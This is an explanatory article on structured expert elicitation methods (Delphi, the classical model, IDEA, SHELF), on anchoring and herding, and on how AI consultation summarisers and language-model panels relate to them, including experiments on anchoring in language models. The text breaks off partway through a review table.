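# AI systems that combine human judgments: lessons from structured expert elicitation

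## Expert elicitation and the AI systems that now combine opinions

Structured expert elicitation means collecting and combining expert judgments by a fixed, recorded procedure. Scientists, regulators and governments use it when they need a number that nobody has been able to measure, such as the chance that a dam will fail. The first formal methods date from the 1950s. AI systems now do some of the same work. Governments use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to condense thousands of written opinions into a few pages of themes, and researchers have questioned panels of language models instead of people. People who build or rely on these systems face problems that elicitation researchers have studied for decades, such as how the wording of a question shifts the answers and how much weight to give each person's judgment.

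### Why decisions rest on judgment

Bodies that decide whether a health service should pay for a new cancer treatment often need to know how long patients will live, but the treatment's trial has followed them for only a limited time. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case. Ayers and colleagues wanted long-term survival figures for people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after treatment with engineered immune cells. The existing study was too short, so they asked clinical experts to estimate survival at later dates, and a web application plotted those estimates next to the study's survival curve.

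Gaps like this are common. Soares and colleagues also cite a review by van Hest and colleagues of 25 company submissions to NICE, which advises the British health service on which treatments to fund. Twenty-three of the submissions used expert opinion, for 173 quantities in all, but only four gave specific details of how the company had obtained that opinion.

O'Hagan (2019) points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that some judgment enters every part of science. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, would reserve formal elicitation for cases where other data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance of getting more. They would hold the elicited judgments to the same standard of control and transparency as measurements.

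The research that Hanea and colleagues review counts against relying on the most eminent person in a field. Neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with how well a person judges uncertain facts, and a diverse group's combined estimate tends to be more accurate than that of one well-credentialed individual.

### Four steps: ask, collect, revise, combine

Elicitation methods differ in detail, but most of them go through the same four steps.

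The analyst starts with a question, which has to mean the same thing to everyone who answers it and have an answer that someone could, in principle, check. For example, an analyst could ask "What percentage of samples of this bacterium will resist this drug in 2030?" but not "How serious is antibiotic resistance?", which meets neither requirement. Analysts usually ask for a range as well as a best guess. A common format has three numbers: a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

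Next, the analyst collects answers from the panellists. Each panellist answers alone, before seeing what anyone else thinks, and gives a first-round estimate with a rationale, the written reasons for it. Few dispute the need for privacy at this stage. Hanea and colleagues compare three leading methods and find that all of them require it, because people who hear a confident or senior colleague first tend to defer.

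The panellists then learn how the others answered, sometimes discuss the differences, and may revise their answers. The methods differ most in this step, and one of them omits it. Discussion brings out evidence that only one person had and exposes cases where two people read the question differently. It also makes the answers depend on one another, so ten panellists who agree may no longer provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

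Finally, the analyst combines the answers into one by a stated rule, which is called pooling. The rule can be a simple average that weights everyone equally, or it can use performance weights, which give more influence to people who have done well on test questions. A group can also discuss the question until it agrees on a single answer.

### Delphi, the classical model, IDEA and SHELF

The oldest of the established methods is Delphi, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Dalkey and Helmer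 did not publish an account in the open literature until 1963, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Panellists in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported that the answers usually converge, mostly between the first round and the second. This convergence does not show that the answers are correct. Khodyakov's *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* counts about 20,000 articles that use or discuss the method, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. Delphi studies typically produce forecasts, research priorities and clinical guidelines.

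Roger Cooke set out the classical model in a 1991 book. Its distinguishing feature is that it weights experts by how well they do on a test. Alongside the questions that matter, experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. Their scores on these set their weights, and they never need to see one another's answers. For instance, one team projecting rates of antibiotic resistance used ten seed questions about resistance rates in earlier years. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which roughly means that the true answers fell inside and outside their ranges about as often as the experts had said.

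The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) borrows from both. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, experts make a private estimate, receive feedback, hold a discussion with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate, after which the estimates are pooled arithmetically. The experts don't have to agree. Researchers in conservation and natural resources have been the protocol's main promoters. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups worked remotely to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

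In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts instead try to agree on one probability distribution for the whole group. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, first developed it in 2008. Experts make individual estimates before meeting with a trained facilitator to seek agreement. If they cannot agree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would make of the group's views. The myeloma study used SHELF, and in *SHELF*, O'Hagan lists nuclear safety, hurricane risk and food safety among the areas where he has run elicitations. The method is still in use, and the University of Sheffield lists a new version of its software from April 2026.

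It is unclear whether the classical model, IDEA or SHELF works best. Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment that compared them directly. People often choose a method because it is customary in their field or fits the budget.

### Anchoring, herding and calibration

Three terms from this research recur throughout.

Anchoring occurs when a number or answer seen beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. When a seller asks £9,000 for a used car, for example, the buyer's own idea of a fair price rises. Soares and colleagues explain that people fix on the initial value and then adjust too little. That value can be their own earlier estimate. Hanea and colleagues note that, in a few sets of IDEA data, experts stayed close to their first-round estimates and moved only when they heard good reasons to.

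Herding occurs when people move their judgments towards those of others without new evidence to justify the move. For example, four guests guess the weight of a pumpkin that none of them has lifted. The last guest privately thinks it weighs six kilos but says four because the other three did. If one of the others had weighed the pumpkin, adopting that guest's figure would have been sensible. An analyst who sees only that the answers have converged therefore cannot tell whether the group has learned something.

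Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single day's outcome is almost no evidence of calibration. Measuring it requires a series of questions with known answers, but elicitation is usually used where known answers are scarce. The classical model addresses this problem by using seed questions.

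### Three kinds of AI system

An opinion summariser turns many people's free-text opinions into themes, counts or a summary. It is well suited to public consultations, in which a government publishes a plan and invites comment. The UK's Department for Transport runs around 55 consultations a year, and a single one can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses (Horton, 2026, *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*). Teams of officials used to spend months sorting the responses by hand.

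The Department for Transport asked the public, transport workers and organisations how to improve transport in England, and in April 2026 it published the results of its AI-assisted analysis of the 6,340 responses. *Better Connected* (2026) explains how the department's Consultation Analysis Tool handled the 19 free-text questions. Several calls to language models, each standing in for a separate analyst, independently proposed themes from the same responses, and further calls merged the duplicates. Officials then read a random sample of responses to each question, added themes that the tool had missed, reworded some, and removed those they thought had no policy use. Finally, the tool marked every response with a 1 or a 0 for each theme, which gave the department estimates of how common each theme was. Road maintenance was the most common theme for drivers.

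This process skipped one of the four steps of an elicitation. Respondents never saw one another's answers, so nobody revised their own. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make the same criticism of open comment periods in general, where people broadcast their views without engaging with the alternatives. Skipping the step at least spares respondents the pressure to follow one another during the exercise, but it doesn't stop campaigns from supplying them with wording beforehand.

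Counting how many responses mention a theme also applies a weighting rule, because it gives each response equal weight. This is so even though MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) says that PlanAI, a similar tool that English planning authorities have been piloting, offers no "weighting of views". Equal weighting may well be right for a consultation, but an elicitation analyst would still want it recorded as a choice, along with the officials' decisions about which themes to drop.

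Other governments use language models in the same way. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that Canada's innovation ministry received 64,600 responses to 26 questions about its national AI strategy and used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to look for common themes. The title suggests that Geist considered the resulting consensus illusory.

A second kind of system drafts a statement that a group can endorse. Members write down their opinions, and a language model looks for common ground and proposes a text. In some designs, the members criticise the draft and the model writes a new one. Enríquez and colleagues include finding areas of agreement among the useful things language models can do for public deliberation, provided that people keep making the decisions. Of the older methods, SHELF is the most similar, with the model acting somewhat like the facilitator.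 The similarity is limited because a SHELF group is trying to agree on what is probably true, while people can endorse a statement for many reasons besides its truth.

Model panels go furthest, since they can replace human panellists entirely. A model panel consists of separate runs of one or more language models, called instances, which answer as if they were an expert panel. The researcher might tell one instance to answer as an oncologist and another as a statistician, collect their first-round estimates, show each a summary of the others' answers, ask again, and pool the results. This process includes all four steps and can take minutes. It is less clear that a model panel provides the benefits of consulting several people. Hanea and colleagues' first reason for using several experts is that any one person has an incomplete picture of the world, drawn from personal experience. Ten runs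 of the same model share the same training, even if the researcher assigns them different professions.

### Where the comparison stops

Elicitation researchers built their methods for small groups and checkable questions. Current advice for the classical model, IDEA and SHELF is to use a panel of four to ten people whom the analyst picks for their expertise. Hanea and colleagues restrict their review to matters of fact and exclude value judgments and stakeholder preferences.

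Respondents to a public consultation choose themselves. In the transport exercise, men aged 60 and over supplied 32% of the public's responses, though they make up 12% of England's population, and the department warns that the sample is unrepresentative. Some respondents may not even be people, a problem that an analyst with eight named experts on a call does not have. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, cites a Mirror report about a British consultation on vaping law in October 2023. It drew 118,756 responses, and the health department identified 76% of them as fraudulent. Almost all the automated responses opposed the planned restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported them.

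A single paragraph from one respondent can also mix factual claims, personal interests and value judgments. A driver who tells the transport department that the local roads are full of dangerous potholes is making a claim that an engineer could check. Motorcyclists who ask to use bus lanes have an interest in the outcome. A respondent who would rather slow everyone down to make journeys safer is trading speed against safety, and no later measurement will show that this trade was correct.

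The line between eliciting estimates and eliciting preferences is less clear in practice than in textbooks. Delphi panels have set research priorities and written clinical guidelines for decades, though neither task has a true answer. Khodyakov's online version at RAND often includes patients, carers and community activists alongside recognised experts. The findings on anchoring and herding may therefore carry over to consultations fairly well, since a leading question or a visible majority can shift a preference as easily as an estimate. Scoring does not carry over in the same way. A researcher can test how often a panel of models is right by giving it seed questions with known answers, but can only check a summary of what 6,340 people want from their transport system against what they wrote.

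## How the question and the first number seen anchor the answers

The analyst influences all the panellists before they give their own numbers, because the question and the briefing already contain numbers. Panellists can influence one another only later, once they know each other's answers.

### The wheel of fortune experiment

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Before people answered, the researchers spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100 and asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. The participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had good reason to ignore its number. Paying them for accuracy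 did not reduce the effect.

Researchers often measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual index for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

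People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so those who began with 1 × 2 × 3 started from a lower number. An expert who makes a quick guess and then reasons from it can go wrong in the same way.

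### Why it happens

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by saying that people adjust too little from the number they start with. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) summarises Epley and Gilovich's version, in which people stop adjusting before they reach an estimate independent of the starting point.

In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, which they called selective accessibility. On their account, asking whether the answer might be 65% makes people think of facts that fit a high figure. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when people give their own estimate.

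The explanations suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, pushing them further from the starting point should help. If the anchor has skewed the evidence they recall, they need reminders of evidence that points away from it, and extra effort alone may do little. Payments did not reduce anchoring in the 1974 experiment, which fits the second explanation, selective accessibility, slightly better but hardly settles which is right.

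Moving towards a number can also be sensible if the number is informative. Last year's infection rate is strong evidence about this year's, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune is no evidence about the United Nations. Most of the numbers in a real elicitation are informative, so an analyst can't treat every move towards a baseline as an error.

### Where anchors get into an elicitation

The question itself can contain an anchor. O'Hagan tested this by asking people on his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. The order of the questions was random, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average to both questions. The same pattern appeared in all ten courses, apart from one reversal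 on one question. O'Hagan says these were not random samples of any population, but the consistency is hard to dismiss.

Answer categories have a related effect, because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories the analyst provides. O'Hagan asked another group how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. "Less than 60" received an average probability of 0.077 as a single category, and a total of 0.104 when he split it into two. The sample was small, and he calls the result supportive rather than conclusive.

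Questions about chains of events contain a less obvious anchor, the probability of each event. If someone draws seven marbles from a bag in which 90% are red, putting each one back before drawing the next, the chance that all seven are red is 48%. Yet most people in one experiment preferred betting on this to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the 90% figure had anchored them. By the same reasoning, people will overestimate the chance that a project with many steps finishes on time and underestimate the chance that a reactor with many parts fails.

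The briefing can also anchor the answers. SHELF panels receive a dossier of the relevant evidence, which O'Hagan recommends because people otherwise rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. The dossier will usually contain past values of the quantity in question. Leaving them out would remove the anchor, but also some of the best evidence.

The order of the best guess and the range matters too. Someone who gives a best guess first may build the range outwards from it and stop too soon. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring on the best guess. O'Hagan mentions other possible causes, such as researchers picking quantities with surprising values and experts giving narrow ranges to look like experts.

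Panellists in a Delphi study see a further anchor after the first round: the group's average or median, shown just before they revise their answers. Belton, Wright and colleagues note in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that panellists now often also receive written rationales, which at least give them something other than a number to respond to.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

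Collecting first-round estimates privately is the simplest way to keep panellists from anchoring on each other's answers, but it doesn't keep them from anchoring on the briefing or the question, which they all see. If a baseline figure in either pulls all ten panellists' estimates upwards, their average will also be too high, and the error can't be detected from the spread of their answers.

A second defence is to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. The expert then has to consider the whole range first, and has an anchor on each side when making the best guess. O'Hagan expects the effects of the two anchors to roughly cancel out. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the two effects are about equally strong.

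Researchers who use the IDEA protocol usually ask for judgments in four steps, which Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, set out. In paraphrase, they are:

1. What is the lowest value that is realistically plausible?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth will fall between your lowest and highest values?

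Each expert chooses their own confidence level, so the analyst has to put the ranges on a common scale. Hemming and colleagues used linear extrapolation to stretch or shrink each range to 80% confidence. If an expert gives a range of 20 to 60, a best estimate of 40 and a confidence of 50%, the 80% range becomes 8 to 72.

Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in which the four-step format produced less overconfidence than asking for values at fixed probabilities. This is the main evidence for the format, but it doesn't show that the order of the first three questions caused the improvement, which could come from the fourth question.

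An old result from Tversky and Kahneman makes this plausible. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. People had to give values that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low, but the outcomes they gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. A second group was shown those values and asked for the odds, and gave an average probability of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time. So people were overconfident when they chose a value to fit a probability, and underconfident when they chose a probability to fit a value, as the fourth IDEA question requires.

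SHELF uses a longer sequence. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range, and to widen the range if they would believe the report. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest bounds in the group and gives everyone another chance to widen their own. The experts give a median only after this step. The median is the value that they think the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. Finally, they give quartiles, which divide each side of the median into two equally likely parts.

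Experts are told the group's outer bounds before they give a median, so they see two of their colleagues' numbers and the first round is not entirely private. Those numbers should push people towards wider ranges, as SHELF's designers want.

O'Hagan has also tested a possible reason for taking an expert's uncertainty from quartiles rather than from a 95% range. He asked course participants to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure of beating, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. It seems that people asked for 95% give a figure that feels very safe. Participants distinguished between the two bounds only when asked for the second, which they reached by adjusting the first. This was again one small sample.

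Each of these countermeasures has a sensible rationale, but the evidence for them is more limited than their wide use suggests. Most experiments test one small part of an elicitation, often on students. O'Hagan explains that a proper comparison of whole protocols would need many real experts, randomly assigned to protocols, to answer many questions whose answers later become known.

### Anchoring in language models

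Such experiments are much easier to run on language models, because a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times, in a new conversation each time. Huang and colleagues ran them on 11 models. In one test, they asked whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than an anchor, and then asked for an estimate. In another, they put an irrelevant statement before the question, for example that a slot machine had stopped on 114. They counted a question as anchored if the shift in estimates was both statistically significant and fairly large.

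Between 22% and 61% of questions met this standard, depending on the model. Small models did worst. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode had the lowest share, and irrelevant numbers anchored it on only 5% of questions. On the higher-or-lower questions, the average index was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, somewhat below the human range.

Prompts that seem likely to reduce anchoring often didn't. Llama-3.1-8B was initially anchored on 34.7% of questions. Telling it to think carefully raised this to 36.8%, and adding background knowledge raised it to 50.5%. Making the model set a standard for its answer first reduced the share to 24.7%, but the same method had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar failures with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which followed an "expert" figure in the prompt even when told to ignore it. Giving the models hints from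 several angles worked better.

All of these models are old now. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones on 50 factual questions. Each anchor was the true value either multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it to either a random-number generator or a reliable source. When the number was supposedly random, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had an index of about 0.95, so it more or less repeated the anchor.

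Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, hoping to dilute the anchor. Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, but the index for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These are descriptive averages, and the planned statistical tests did not confirm any anchoring effect or any benefit from the five estimates.

The low figures for the strongest models are only limited evidence that they resist anchoring. Jhang had to downgrade the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because these models could already answer too many of the questions correctly. A model that can retrieve the right answer doesn't need to rely on an anchor, but analysts use elicitation when there is no right answer to retrieve.

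In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but an index between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities. Bose points out that relying on the anchor for invented commodities may be perfectly rational, because it was the only information in the prompt. The model did not show the partial reliance on the anchor that people show when they know something about the answer. Bose had not yet tested questions on which the model has some knowledge, though most questions for an expert panel are of this kind.

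A model's confidence seems to affect anchoring separately from its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models resisted anchors even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence could still be anchored even when their answers were accurate.

Any single anchoring index also warrants some caution. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran the anchoring test in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the system prompt, the distance and placement of the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers. The index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have justified any of these versions in a published paper. An organisation that wants to know whether its own model panel anchors therefore needs to test that panel with its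 own prompts and the kind of question it asks.

### When the baseline is informative

Financial forecasting is a more realistic test than slot machines. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 small and medium-sized models read companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. In one version the models gave the forecast directly, and in the other they gave an adjustment to the average of professional analysts' forecasts. Starting from the average raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the error against the earnings companies later reported, so choosing the method that agreed more with analysts would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

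Other baselines improve the estimate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the crowd's estimate as the most powerful single input a model can receive on questions with a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a probability. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate.

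A model that has seen the market price adds little independent judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models that received market data gave probabilities close to the market's. An alternative is to have the model forecast without seeing the price and combine the two numbers afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this on a set of heavily traded markets, where the market was more accurate than the AI system. The best combination gave about a third of the weight to the AI system and was more accurate than either the system or the market alone. On another benchmark, where the system was already more accurate than the market, adding the market price did not improve the forecasts.

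### When people see the AI's answer first

A language model's estimate can itself anchor a person's judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* studied this in computational pathology, where software helps to assess tissue samples. Participants made one assessment on their own and later another with the AI system's advice. The advice had a moderate anchoring effect, with a coefficient of around 0.5. Roughly, if the system's figure was ten points higher, the participant's tended to be five points higher.

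Some movement toward the system's advice would be welcome if the system were good. However, participants moved toward the advice whether following it would have improved their own assessment or made it worse, and this effect appeared to grow under time pressure. This is a problem for the usual assurance that a human checks the output, since organisations often buy these systems because their staff are short of time.

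There appears to be no comparable experiment on draft summaries. A list of themes probably still affects how someone then reads the responses, particularly if selective accessibility is at work, because the list would make matching passages easier to notice. The Department for Transport's officials read their random sample after the tool had proposed its themes. If they had the list in front of them, they probably added fewer themes than the tool had missed. The number of themes requested may also be an anchor. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* examines how a number in the prompt changes how many errors a model reports, and a request for "the ten main themes" could plausibly affect a summariser in the same way.

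### Estimate first, then look

The evidence supports recording each panellist's own estimate before showing them anyone else's, whether from a colleague, a market or an AI system. The analyst should ask for the extremes before the best guess, and vary the order of any questions that contain numbers. If a baseline is good evidence, the analyst should introduce it after the first estimate and keep both answers, to see how far it moved people.

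For a model panel this requires little more than a second set of runs. With people, a second round takes up experts' time, and Belton and colleagues note that when many panellists drop out, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave. If the analyst has held back useful information, the first estimates will also be less accurate than they could have been, so they are a poor basis for a decision on their own.

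The extra work is greatest for public consultations, because departments want to avoid reading responses without the AI's themes. A department could have two officials read a few hundred responses and write their own list of themes before they see the tool's list. This would take perhaps a few days per consultation, and it would give the department an estimate of what the tool had missed, uninfluenced by the tool's own list.

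## How Delphi rounds work and how accurate they are

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gives a purpose for each of Delphi's three main features. Anonymity keeps dominant people from swaying the rest. The summary between rounds, which Dalkey calls controlled feedback, cuts out the irrelevant talk that fills many meetings. Using a statistic, usually the median, as the group's answer means that no one has to give in.

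### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what percentage of samples of a certain bacterium will resist a certain drug in 2030. The facilitator first has to choose a panel. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, lists criteria that RAND researchers suggested, such as professional standing and years of experience, but found little evidence that experts gave different answers from other people. In one study, 26 specialists and 25 housewives made similar forecasts about communications services in the home. In another, 192 engineering students and 58 senior scientists and administrators gave similar answers about how technology would change American values. These studies mostly compared the groups' answers with each other rather than checking whether they were correct, and it is unclear who would count as an expert on future values,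 so the studies are a poor reason to ask non-specialists about drug resistance.

The ministry recruits nine microbiologists, who each send in a first-round estimate and their reasons for it. Their estimates are 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30, 35 and 60%. The median is 22%, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers, are 18% and 30%. The panellist who said 60% explains that a resistant strain has already become dominant in hospitals in a neighbouring country.

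The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the quartiles and an anonymous summary of the rationales. In the classic procedure that OBrien describes, only panellists with unusual answers had to justify them. Many recent studies collect comments from everyone and give panellists more feedback. Panellists in *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse* saw their own earlier scores next to the group's, along with summaries of the written answers and any dissent. *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* describes a panel that received full arguments as well as a summary for statements on which it had reached consensus. Twenty-six of the panel's 30 members took part in all three rounds, which is good retention for a Delphi study.

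The microbiologists now estimate again. Several raise their estimates because they find the news about the resistant strain relevant, and the new answers are 18, 20, 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 35 and 55%. If a third round changes almost nothing, the facilitator stops and reports the median, 25%.

Dalkey gives an argument for using the median. If the true figure is above the median of 25%, everyone who said 25% or less was at least as far off as the median. If it is below 25%, the same is true of everyone who said 25% or more. The median is therefore at least as close to the truth as half the panel. This is a weak guarantee, because if the panel is badly wrong in one direction, the median will be too. The median also doesn't show that one panellist still says 55%, so the ministry should ask for the spread and the rationales as well as the median.

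### Stopping at consensus or at stability

A facilitator can stop when enough panellists agree, or when their answers stop changing. OBrien describes the classic rule as repeating the cycle until it no longer significantly changes the panel's views. Many medical studies set a level of agreement instead. *Delphi consensus on Thoroughbred yearling sales endoscopy in Australasia*, for example, defined consensus in advance as 75% agreement and planned two to four rounds. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, call the usual thresholds of 70 to 80% arbitrary.

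The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. If support for a statement rises from 55% to 76% between the first two rounds, a study with a 75% threshold would stop, even though opinions are still changing quickly and nobody knows where they would settle. If a panel splits evenly, hears the arguments, and splits evenly again, its answers are stable, and the disagreement is a finding that decision-makers should hear about. But a facilitator who needs 75% agreement would have to keep asking until some people gave in or dropped out.

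Requiring consensus also undermines the statistical group answer, one of Dalkey's three features. He wanted it partly because it reduces the pressure to conform, and he expected that opinions might still differ widely at the end. Stopping the rounds once answers stabilize fits this aim better, though stable answers can still be wrong.

### RAND's experiments in 1968

Dalkey and his colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They ran ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They had to guess, and their answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

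Two experiments compared controlled feedback with face-to-face discussion. In the first, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by each method. The discussions were fairly disciplined, with groups listing what they knew and trying several ways of reaching an answer. Even so, the groups using questionnaires with controlled feedback were more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

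In the second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The table shows how the median changed at each stage and includes results from other parts of the programme.

| Change to the group median | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
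| After feedback, 11 groups together | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| After feedback, 23-person experiment | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the discussion that followed | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Second try a day later, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Second try half an hour later, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

When feedback changed the median, the new median was more accurate 64% of the time. Asking people to think again without showing them the other answers did not help, which suggests the improvement came from the feedback. Still, the median got worse on almost a quarter of the questions, and Dalkey called the average improvement small.

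Dalkey writes in his summary that discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not, but the evidence for this is mixed. He cites an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi was more accurate on 13 and the students' usual methods on two. When Campbell then brought the groups together to talk, those that had used Delphi made seven of nine forecasts worse, but the others made six of nine better. Discussion may have added little once people had exchanged estimates.

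Sharing rationales did not improve accuracy either. In one experiment, students whose second-round answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down their reasons, and the whole group received a summary of the reasons. The group improved no more than a control group that saw only numbers. Dalkey noted that the students had exchanged opinions but no hard information. A student's reason for guessing a number of telephones is probably less useful than new information from an expert, such as a microbiologist's news of a resistant strain.

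The experiments also showed that convergence can be misleading. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a narrow spread suggested accuracy. After feedback, people moved towards the median far more strongly than towards the correct answer, so the spread shrank much faster than the median's error. A given spread therefore went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Anyone who treats the final range as a measure of uncertainty will be overconfident, so a facilitator should publish the first-round spread as well.

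Self-ratings gave a better warning of error, but only when averaged across the group. Students rated their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5, and the subgroup who rated themselves highly was no more accurate than the whole group. But when the group's average rating was 3 or more and the first-round answers were close together, the median answer was typically off by only about 15%. When the average rating was below 2, the median was typically off by a factor of three or more.

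### Sackman's critique and the replies

RAND also published the best-known attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman objected that researchers chose experts unsystematically, asked vague questions, accepted snap judgments on complex issues, and rarely checked the results against anything independent. He attributed the apparent consensus to group suggestion and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established that it worked.

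Helmer, Delphi's co-inventor, called this a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses. OBrien reports that another critic, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Sackman had conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven", and had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. Helmer accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and wanted more research. OBrien concluded in 1978 that the method's validity had still not been established.

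Sackman was right that people were using Delphi much faster than they were checking it. Dalkey's own results also give some support to the charge of group suggestion, because agreement grew faster than accuracy. But even with better questionnaires, Sackman's preferred alternative, someone would still have to combine the answers when experts disagree.

Delphi's supporters made the dispute harder to settle by defining the method loosely. In *The Delphi Method*, a collection of papers, Linstone and Turoff (1975) declined to give a detailed definition and called Delphi more of an art than a science. A method this loosely defined is hard to test because its defenders can blame any failure on poor execution.

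### Rowe and Wright's review

By the end of the century there were enough experiments to count. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Tied | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
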